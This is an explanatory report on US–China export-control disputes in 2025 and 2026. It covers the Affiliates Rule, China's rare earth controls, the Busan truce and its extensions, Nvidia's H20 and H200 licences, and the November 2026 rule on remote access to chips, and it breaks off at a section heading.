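The London exchange held through the summer. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned by organisations on the list. Ten days later China announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export some goods containing Chinese rare earths. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Their governments have since extended the suspensions into January 2027.

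### How the rule counted ownership

Under the old standard, the restrictions on a listed company covered its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. A listed company could set up a new firm and go on buying until BIS caught up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) closed this gap by restricting any foreign company in which listed organisations together hold at least 50 percent, directly or through other firms. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury Department, which has long used it for financial sanctions. The text works through an example with four companies:

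1. Company A is on the Entity List under strict terms. Suppliers need a licence to send it any American item, and BIS presumes it will refuse. A owns 35 percent of Company C.
2. Company B is on the list under milder terms, and BIS judges applications case by case. B owns 15 percent of Company C.
3. Company C is not on the list, but its two listed owners hold 50 percent between them, so the rule covers it. A's strict terms apply to C, and would apply even if A held the 15 percent and B the 35.
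4. Company C owns half of Company D, so the rule covers D as well.

Once the rule covers C, BIS counts all of C's stake in D. It does not multiply the stakes, which would give A and B only a quarter of D.

Companies can easily avoid the threshold. If B sold one percentage point of C to an unlisted buyer, listed ownership would fall to 49 percent, and both C and D would escape the automatic restriction. BIS tried to discourage this by telling exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign and investigate. The rule would not have covered Honor after Huawei sold it in 2020, unless the buyers were on the list.

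Exporters had to find out who owned their customers. An exporter that sold to a covered affiliate without a licence broke the law even if it had not known about the owners. If it was unsure of the ownership percentage, it had to determine it or apply for a licence. BIS allowed some transactions to continue for 60 days.

The most common estimate of the rule's reach comes from WireScreen (2025), a company that sells data on Chinese corporate ownership. It counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities, against roughly 1,300 China-related names on the list itself. This overstates the number of working businesses because it includes firms that had closed or lost their registration, but it also omits affiliates in other countries. WireScreen found that only about a third of listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold, so a limited number of large groups probably account for most of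 the total. MOFCOM spoke of "thousands" of companies, and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise figure.

When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, it estimated that a year's suspension would save only 245 licence applications. The number may be this small because many of the affected firms bought little from the United States, or because BIS expected suppliers to drop these customers rather than apply for licences.

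### China's claim over foreign goods

On 9 October MOFCOM issued six announcements, some jointly with China's customs administration, covering rare earths, the equipment and technology for processing them, lithium batteries and superhard materials. The same day it put TechInsights, the firm that had taken apart Huawei's phone, on its unreliable entity list, as the law firm Fredrikson (2025) noted.

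The most ambitious announcement was MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). It required foreign companies to get Chinese licences for trade between two other countries, which China had never done before, according to the law firm White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. The notice covered three kinds of goods:

- **Foreign goods with Chinese content.** These were certain magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets, the metal pieces from which chip factories deposit thin films. They needed a licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. For a $200 electric motor, 20 cents' worth would be enough.
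- **Foreign goods made with Chinese technology** for mining, smelting, magnet production or recycling.
- **Listed items of Chinese origin** that a foreign company exports again.

The re-export clause took effect at once. The two clauses on foreign-made goods would start on 1 December.

MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users, companies on its control lists, and subsidiaries at least 50 percent owned by a listed company. It would decide case by case on materials for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, for memory chips with at least 256 layers, and for AI research with potential military uses.

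Nearly every part of China's rules had an American model. The United States also claims authority over foreign goods that contain enough controlled American content, and the clause on Chinese technology works like the foreign direct product rule. The 14-nanometre line matches the one BIS drew in October 2022, and the ownership clause resembles the Affiliates Rule. When the United States complained, MOFCOM replied that the American content threshold can be as low as zero. But the United States sorts countries into groups and spares its allies many restrictions, while China's rules apply to every country and officials distinguish between them later, when they handle licences. Geopolitechs' *Expert Suggests China Could Differentiate the U.S. From Other Countries* argues that this leaves countries such as India and Japan unsure whether they are targets.

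Washington and Beijing disagreed about how far the claim extended. Greer said that a phone made in South Korea and sold in Australia would need China's approval because of the chips inside it. MOFCOM called such descriptions a distortion and said the rule covered only magnets, sputtering targets and related components. The list attached to the notice names neither phones nor chips, which supports MOFCOM and makes Greer's example doubtful. But his underlying worry had a basis in the form MOFCOM wrote for exporters to pass to their customers. Under that form, a product built from the listed components also needs a licence if Chinese rare earths exceed 0.1 percent of its value.

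### A reply to Washington or an older plan?

MOFCOM gave both explanations. A few days after the announcements, MOFCOM (2025) called them a normal step in refining its export control system. It then complained of a "string of new restrictive measures" that the United States had introduced in the 20 days after trade talks in Madrid, and named the Affiliates Rule among them.

The dates suggest that China was responding to the Affiliates Rule. The Egmont Institute's *Hall of Mirrors* says negotiators met in Madrid on 14 September and appeared to agree to avoid further escalation. Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the “50% Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule”* says Washington had reportedly been holding back new technology restrictions during the talks, and Bessent, the treasury secretary, seems to have promised not to add any. BIS issued the Affiliates Rule 15 days after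 the Madrid meeting. China responded on its first working day after the National Day holiday.

American officials denied breaking any promise. Greer called the agreement on export controls "non-existent" and China's complaint "pretextual", according to a transcript in Buyside Digest's *Bessent Floats Longer Tariff Truce for China Rare Earth Delay*. No published text contains such a promise, but CSIS believes the United States had made one in London, at least implicitly.

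There is good evidence that China had prepared the regime earlier. A Chinese regulation of October 2024 lets MOFCOM control foreign-made goods with Chinese content, foreign-made goods produced with Chinese technology, and re-exported Chinese goods. The 2025 notice lists the same three categories in the same order. MOFCOM also says it assessed the effects on supply chains and notified other governments beforehand. It could hardly have done all that and drafted six technical announcements in ten days, most of which were a public holiday.

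Beijing had other reasons to act in October. The United States was due to start charging fees on Chinese ships on the 14th. Bessent said that Chinese trade official Li Chenggang had warned in August that China would cause "global chaos" if the fees took effect. Trump and Xi were also due to meet at the end of the month. A Sinica Podcast commentary, whose author had held meetings in Beijing in September, says people there believed their tough response to the April tariffs had impressed Trump. By this account, China escalated to get a deal. The Egmont Institute adds that China's hold on rare earths might not last, since the Pentagon had just invested $400 million in an American producer.

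By June, US officials had drafted their own measure, a rule on subsidiaries, and even before the London talks they were debating how to time it to avoid disrupting negotiations, according to Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*.

So the Affiliates Rule probably affected when China acted, and may have inspired the ownership clause, but it did not cause China to build the system. This makes the episode weaker evidence that unilateral measures provoke retaliation than the ten-day gap suggests. Without the rule, Beijing would still have had the legal powers, a dispute over ships and a summit to prepare for, but it would have had more difficulty presenting the announcements as a response to American escalation.

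### The 100 percent tariff threat

On 10 October Trump said he would impose an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November and restrict exports of all critical software. He also threatened to cancel his meeting with Xi, the Atlantic Council reported. MOFCOM said China did not want a tariff war "but we are not afraid of one" (Moritsugu 2025).

Greer told reporters on 15 October that the tariff and further export controls were already in draft, but that the United States would use them only if China put its new system into effect. The two governments had been renewing their tariff truce every 90 days, and Bessent suggested that the United States might accept a longer one if China delayed the system. Greer also doubted that China could run it. "The scope and the scale [of the plan] is just unimaginable", he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). The leaders reached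 their deal two days before the tariff was due to take effect, and Trump did not impose it.

### Nexperia and the carmakers

Meanwhile, companies in third countries were losing supplies. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and appliances, belongs to the Chinese firm Wingtech, which the United States had put on the Entity List in December 2024. The Affiliates Rule therefore covered Nexperia. On 30 September, a day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at the company, saying that poor management put Europe's chip supply at risk. China then barred Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of its chips, from exporting them. The law firm Wiley's *United States and China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal* (2025) describes the Dutch intervention as likely linked to the American rule.

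Carmakers soon ran short of parts, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. The chips were cheap and ordinary, but replacing them meant testing and approving new parts. The Netherlands had its own reasons to intervene, so the American rule was not the only cause of the shortage. Trump and Xi still had to settle the issue, and the White House's account of their Busan deal includes China's promise to let Nexperia's exports resume.

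### What the two sides suspended

The United States and China published no joint text, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* notes. The terms below come mainly from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) and from MOFCOM. The dates for China's October measures come from the legal site Mondaq, and the dates for its mineral ban come from People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

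| Side | Measure | Term |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates Rule | Suspended from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 |
| United States | Port fees and related measures against Chinese shipping | Suspended for one year |
| United States | Tariffs | Fentanyl tariff cut from 20 to 10 percent; higher reciprocal tariff suspended to 10 November 2026, with 10 percent still payable |
| China | The six announcements of 9 October | Suspended from 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026 |
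| China | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended to 27 November 2026 |
| China | Measures against American shipping | Suspended for one year |
| China | Tariffs imposed in retaliation since March 2025 | Suspended |
| China | Soybean purchases | 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025, then 25 million a year to 2028 |

The White House listed several other Chinese promises, including tighter control of fentanyl ingredients and an end to investigations of American chip companies. MOFCOM's vaguer version mentions cooperation on fentanyl, more farm trade and "the handling of individual cases", without quantities.

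The American and Chinese accounts differ most on rare earths. The White House said China would issue general licences for American users and their suppliers, which it called "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". MOFCOM's account of the talks does not mention general licences, and China Briefing's *How Will China’s Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025) noted that China had not confirmed the claim. China's April 2025 licensing rule, which had caused the magnet shortage, stayed in force.

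China also never suspended its December 2024 ban on dual-use exports to American military users. The United States kept the Entity List and its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. BIS only stopped extending the list to affiliates.

Bessent described the central exchange to Fox Business, saying the United States would suspend its rule "in return for" the suspension of China's rare earth licensing regime (Kharon). The Affiliates Rule had been in force for 42 days, but much of what China gave up had not yet taken effect. China suspended its announcements on 7 November, a day before several of them would have taken effect and more than three weeks before it would have begun licensing foreign-made goods. Those controls could have stopped production far outside China.

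The exchange also made the American security argument harder to believe. In September BIS had written that protecting national security "necessitates adoption of the Affiliates rule, or a stricter rule", but six weeks later it suspended the rule. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) does not say that the danger had passed or mention China or a trade deal. It says only that BIS will continue to evaluate the security interests involved.

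### How an expiry date works

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year rather than repealing it. It published two sets of instructions in one document. The first removed the rule's provisions on 10 November 2025, and the second would restore them on 10 November 2026 unless officials acted to prevent it.

If BIS had repealed the rule, it would have needed a new regulation to restore the restrictions, and Beijing would have called that a new attack. Because BIS only suspended the rule, the restrictions would return unless it renewed the suspension. China therefore had a reason to keep its side of the bargain until the renewal date, and then to ask for another renewal.

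China's suspensions work the same way, which limits what either government can gain from a suspension. Washington could let the Affiliates Rule return only if it was ready for the rare earth regime to return too. The arrangement holds as long as each government fears the other's measure more than it wants its own. It could also fail by accident if a missed deadline or an unrelated dispute brought both sets of controls back.

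Negotiators can bargain over the length of the suspension, as Bessent did when he offered a longer truce. A short suspension keeps up the pressure, but negotiators must spend their time on renewals, and companies cannot plan investments around a rule that may return in weeks. A long one gives the target more time to prepare, which is also a risk of delaying a control. During the year that began in November 2025, affiliates could stock up on American goods, and listed companies could sell enough shares in those affiliates to bring their stakes below 50 percent.

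### The extensions of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security filed its extension on 5 November 2026, four days before the suspension was due to end. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moves the end date to 10 January 2027. It gives no reason for the extension and, like the document from a year earlier, does not mention China.

MOFCOM followed on 9 November, the day before its own deadline. It extended the suspension of the October 2025 measures to 10 January as well, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report. It also extended by two months the suspension of its April 2025 ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations. Exporters still have to apply for a licence to supply them, so the suspension replaces the ban with a licence requirement. Xinhua's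 *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) says that the decision carried out what the two governments had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks, so they probably negotiated the matching two-month periods too.

The suspension of the mineral ban had a separate expiry date. On 24 November, three days before that date and shortly after new American chip curbs had taken effect, MOFCOM extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told the Global Times that the decision showed "continued goodwill and flexibility".

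Two months is a much shorter reprieve than the year agreed in Busan. The governments were negotiating a more lasting trade deal and may have expected it to replace the suspensions soon. Whether or not Beijing planned it, the separate dates give it an advantage, because 17 days before it has to decide about gallium, germanium and antimony, it will know whether Washington has renewed the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

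## Nvidia's licences for China and the pause in new rules, 2025–2026

The Busan truce left the American limits on advanced AI chips in place, but the Trump administration was already loosening them through licences. In July 2025 it reversed a three-month-old ban on Nvidia's H20 chip, and in December it agreed to let the company sell China the much more powerful H200. It also stopped issuing most new export controls on China. By November 2026 Nvidia was no longer shipping H200s to China, whose government had restricted imports of the chip.

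### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits BIS set in October 2023, as it had done with the A800 and H800 for the 2022 limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a research group that was concerned about security because the Chinese internet company Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large AI model. The group thought the facility was "very likely in breach" of existing limits on supercomputers.

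The notice took effect at once. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion, Computer Weekly reported. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and expected to lose $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter, according to Fortune (2025).

On 14 July, 96 days after the first notice, Nvidia said the government would soon grant licences. AMD expected the same for its MI308 chip. The Strategist noted that American and Chinese negotiators were due to meet in Stockholm two weeks later. Around the time of the London talks in June, Kevin Hassett had said high-end chips were not up for negotiation.

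### Fifteen percent of the revenue

In August Trump made the licences conditional on Nvidia and AMD giving the government 15 percent of the revenue from their sales to China. He said he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "to pay us as a country something" (quoted in Dong, 2026, *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*). Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies with sensitive technology to sell (Fortune, 2025).

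The government did not put the arrangement into a regulation. A White House spokeswoman said its legality was "still being ironed out", according to Tom's Hardware, and a BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not list the payment as a condition. In a filing that month, quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia described the 15 percent as an "expectation" and said it had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences. The government's share would have been $1.2 billion on the $8 billion of sales that Nvidia had expected to lose in a single quarter.

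Trump called the H20 "obsolete", but Chinese officials still questioned its safety. Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator discussed with Nvidia whether someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely.

### The terms for the H200

In December 2025, weeks after the Busan meeting, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, and that the US government would take a 25 percent cut. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. In October 2023, BIS had set the main performance threshold at 4,800, less than a quarter of the new ceiling.

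Nvidia could apply only if it met several conditions:

- The sales must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for them.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed half of what American customers have received. If they had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy 500,000.
- The buyer must screen its own customers so that barred organisations cannot use the chips remotely. Nvidia must also give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
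- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad and for chips sent to China from a third country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. The day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff on such chips, with exemptions for nearly every use inside the United States. Routing the chips through the United States therefore allowed the government to collect its share through the tariff.

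Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), justified the decision in the agency's announcement by saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### Can the government charge for a licence?

The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with" an export licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on goods "exported from any State".

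The strongest legal objection to the 15 percent charge on the H20 was that it looked like a forbidden licence fee, since companies would pay it in return for permission to export. The constitutional objection was weaker because many of the chips would go straight from Taiwan to China and so would not be exported from any American state, as CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* explains. The H200 tariff was less open to the first objection because it separated the payment from the licence on paper, but more open to the constitutional one because it turned the chips into exports from the United States.

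Dong, a lawyer at a technology safety group, considers both charges illegal and argues that the tariff is a licence fee collected in a different way. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) is more cautious. It found no court decision on what the fee ban covers, and it notes that the tariff might apply to some chips for domestic use and would not apply to any made in America for China. But it also doubts that Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act authorises the tariff. That section lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, and these chips enter the country only because the government requires them to.

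A court may never decide whether the charges are legal. Nvidia has little reason to sue, because if the government lost, it could refuse the licences. By March 2026 two Nvidia shareholders had gone to court, but only to obtain company records. Dong thinks that competitors, cloud companies and American customers with delayed orders could challenge the charges.

Even if the charges are legal, they are a poor substitute for a Chinese concession. The money comes from Nvidia or, if it raises its prices, from its Chinese customers, and Beijing promises nothing in return. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, warned that by taking a 15 percent share, the government was telling China and American allies that security principles "are negotiable for the right fee". In *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports selling the H200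 to China, also urges the government to stop asking for a share.

### Chips waiting in Hong Kong

China was slow to accept the offer. In January 2026 it signalled that its companies should buy the H200 only in "special circumstances", according to investingLive's *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026). Roy (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that the White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the chip.

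The US government approved 10 Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, and several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. The tariff on those sales would be about $600 million if customs officials valued the chips at their sale price.

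About 600,000 more H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That is six times as many as the 10 approved buyers would have had even if each had received 10,000. The $2.4 billion cannot account for the chips in Hong Kong, because it would come to only $4,000 each, far too low for an H200. Either Nvidia sold most of them in other quarters or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

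On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume, but she did not explain why. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). After the United States permitted H200 sales, there was one quarter of substantial reported sales before they stopped.

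### Were the licences a concession?

American officials suggested that the licences were part of the trade negotiations. Bessent called the lifting of chip restrictions "all part of a mosaic" in the talks, which The Strategist linked to American efforts to get more rare earth magnets. Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst quoted by Fortune (2025), saw the H20 licences as part of the trade truce and the government's 15 percent share of sales as an add-on to raise revenue.

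Chinese officials denied having asked for the H20. Their denial is not conclusive, because admitting that they wanted the chip could have led the United States to demand concessions in return. But the published accounts of the Busan deal do not mention Nvidia's chips, and Beijing's later restrictions suggest that it had not conceded much for the H200.

The administration also had reasons to allow the sales without any Chinese concession. Huang had lobbied for months. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said some officials "have been convinced" that it was better to keep China dependent on the H20 than to ban it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher*. After Busan, Trump suggested that Nvidia would talk to Chinese officials itself while Washington acted as "referee", according to Just Security's *Trump’s Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration*. His description makes it less likely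 that the two presidents had already settled a concession on chips.

The decisions probably helped the talks, but China probably did not make any particular promise in return. China's AI companies wanted more computing power, but its government also wanted them to stop relying on American chips, so permission to buy the chips mattered more to companies such as Tencent than to the government. The government may have valued the precedent of negotiating over security controls more than the chips. Just Security argues that Xi left Busan knowing that these controls were negotiable "if the price is right".

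### New controls on hold

Washington held back new restrictions while it relaxed the limits on Nvidia. In mid-2025 Winter-Levy said the administration had not taken "any action" to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, because it feared China would cut off rare earths and the trade talks would suffer. The White House's own AI plan, published in July, had called for controls on the subsystems inside these machines. AmCham China reported that the United States had put new export regulations on hold and was adding fewer companies to the Entity List.

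This first pause did not last. BIS added no organisations to the Entity List between March and September 2025, then added 32 in September and 29 in October, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS issued the Affiliates Rule during the same weeks.

The pause after Busan was longer. The Commerce Department stopped taking export control actions that affected China, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* by the CSIS researchers Koren and Spicher (2026). BIS had added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024, but by 26 June 2026 it had gone eight months without adding any.

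The interagency committee had approved more than 100 companies for the Entity List, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT, but Commerce had not published their names, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), a Reuters report. At least 75 Chinese companies awaiting listing worked in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI. Sources told Reuters that Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalation. Suppliers do not have to comply with a listing until BIS publishes it, so Commerce could delay one that the committee had already approved.

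Miller & Chevalier attributes some of BIS's inactivity to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Those could explain why BIS had still not issued the replacement for the AI diffusion rule that it promised in May 2025, but they don't explain as well why it left finished decisions unpublished.

Enforcement continued during the pause. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments of equipment through South Korea, a route it had begun using after BIS listed a customer. BIS also withdrew three factories in China, effective at the end of 2025, from a programme that had let them receive certain American goods without individual licences.

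### What the pause cost

A list of companies goes out of date quickly. BIS listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, then had to amend the entry in 2022 and 2024 as the firm changed its name. As long as BIS publishes no updates, a supplier that checks the list will not find a company's new name.

According to Reuters, several of the companies awaiting listing had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland in September 2025. Officials had also identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. Philip Luck of CSIS thought the lack of new listings was probably letting American technology reach adversaries. That is likely, but nobody has published an estimate of how much technology reached them, and some companies awaiting listing may not have bought anything American during the delay.

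The effect of a listing also depends on the company. DeepSeek already needed a licence to buy advanced AI chips directly, so a listing would mainly restrict its access to less sensitive goods. A listing would restrict CXMT more, because it would cover American equipment that the company could still buy under the countrywide rules.

### May and June 2026

Trump and Xi reaffirmed the Busan truce when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026). The truce had never covered the main American chip controls, so reaffirming it did not settle what Washington could do about them.

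That month BIS reminded exporters that they still needed licences to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, even if the chips were going to another country. BIS had stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule without replacing it, and Reuters reported that this might have let Chinese companies obtain chips abroad. MOFCOM was probably referring to the reminder when, on 4 June, it condemned a move to close "regulatory loopholes". The ministry's spokeswoman called on the United States to end its "discriminatory measures", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), but the report mentions no countermeasure.

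China responded more forcefully after the Pentagon listed leading Chinese technology firms as linked to the military. MOFCOM put 10 American firms on its export control list on 22 June, and China barred 46 from government procurement. Chinese exporters could no longer send the 10 firms dual-use goods, and nobody in any country could pass them such goods of Chinese origin. The 10 included the rare earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which Washington needed to become less dependent on China. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, advised clients to check four Chinese blacklists.

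China responded to the Pentagon's label with an export control, although the label itself is not one. The Commerce Department's restraint could not protect American companies from a dispute that the Pentagon had started.

### The September summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes a tariff reduction covering $30 billion of trade, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It does not mention chips or export controls by name, but it extends the outcomes of the Kuala Lumpur talks, where negotiators had prepared the Busan terms, so the two governments dealt indirectly with the controls they had suspended. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

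Bessent said the truce would run for two more months. The short extension left rare earth supplies and technology restrictions for the next round of talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Bessent said China was meeting its target for soybeans but was behind on a promise to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. The United States had added no Chinese company to the Entity List from the Busan meeting until at least the end of June, largely to avoid provoking Beijing, but American officials said rare earth deliveries were still falling short in September.

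## The remote-access rule and the Shenzhen summit, November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration announced its first major new chip control on China since the Busan truce. The rule requires overseas data centres to get American approval before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China threatened countermeasures, but five days after the meeting it extended its pause on mineral restrictions.

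### Renting chips abroad

Earlier American controls treated chips as goods. A Chinese company could not import an H100, but it could pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its software on a thousand of them and send back the results. This did not count as an export to China because the chips stayed in Malaysia.

The remote-access gap predated the chip controls. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Rasser and Wolf pointed out in 2022 that Chinese developers could rent access to chips they were barred from buying. Some were doing so by spring 2023, but the US government left the gap open for more than three years after that.

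Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which he said gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them. The House passed the bill, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, but the administration acted by regulation before it became law.

### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached a condition to the chips themselves rather than classifying the rental of a chip as an export. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on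 such customers after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the licence. This applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS has used for single chips since 2023. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. Several large Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s under 2026 licences. A small firm could still rent a few hundred chips without anyone needing a licence, but a company training a leading AI model would need far more.

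BIS counts "linked" data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

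The rule has two large exceptions. It does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products or videos for users of online shops and social media. Chinese companies may also keep renting capacity in data centres inside the United States, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026). The second exception looks odd in a rule meant to keep computing power from China, but it probably follows from the method BIS chose, because a chip installed in Texas never leaves the country and so needs no export licence.

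Under a separate part of the rule, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Shipments to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes as monthly. A supplier therefore needs a licence to send chips to a Malaysian cloud company but not to its American competitor in Malaysia. The American company is still subject to the rule on Chinese customers.

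The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that a processor they make for certain foreign designers falls outside the controls. It formally repeals the AI diffusion rule, 18 months after BIS said it would.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that it applied to the most advanced chips in 2022. The government can therefore make the rule strict or lenient through its licensing decisions, without publishing anything new.

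### Who wrote the rule, and why that week

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) distanced itself from the rule in its announcement. It stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the National Security Council and the Treasury wrote the text and directed the work. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

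The wording reflects a dispute inside the administration. In *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, Caputo and Curi (2026) cite six unnamed sources who said that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips three times, in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it back each time. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China", and the others replied that China was already doing what he feared. A Commerce Department spokeswoman denied part of this account.

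Those approvals concerned companies suspected of passing chips to China, above all Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia. It is not clear whether they included the remote-access rule. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and Justice had since taken the lead.

No official explained why the rule came out three days before the summit. Officials had been working on it for some time, and The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had reported on the drafting while it was under way. In November, the Republicans' recent defeat in the midterm elections and news of the Megaspeed affair strengthened officials and lawmakers who wanted tighter controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation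 after Nvidia saga* (2026). Bessent had also publicly criticised Commerce for acting too late on Megaspeed.

The administration may have wanted something to bargain with in Shenzhen, but the domestic explanation fits the evidence better. US officials were complaining about slow deliveries of rare earth magnets, as they had before the letters of May 2025. But in 2025 they said openly that they would lift the restrictions if China sped up deliveries, and they made no such offer this time.

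Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that officials were preparing for a Chinese response when they announced the rule. The rule cannot have surprised the American trade negotiators, because Treasury Secretary Bessent had negotiated much of the truce and his department helped direct the drafting.

As he left for Asia on 16 November, Trump said of his two secretaries that "one wants to be friendly with China, and one wants to have a blowup" (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*). He added that he understood both sides and would make a decision. He was answering questions about the dispute over Megaspeed, but the remark gave Beijing some reason to think that he had not settled how far the restrictions would go.

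### From the filing to the summit

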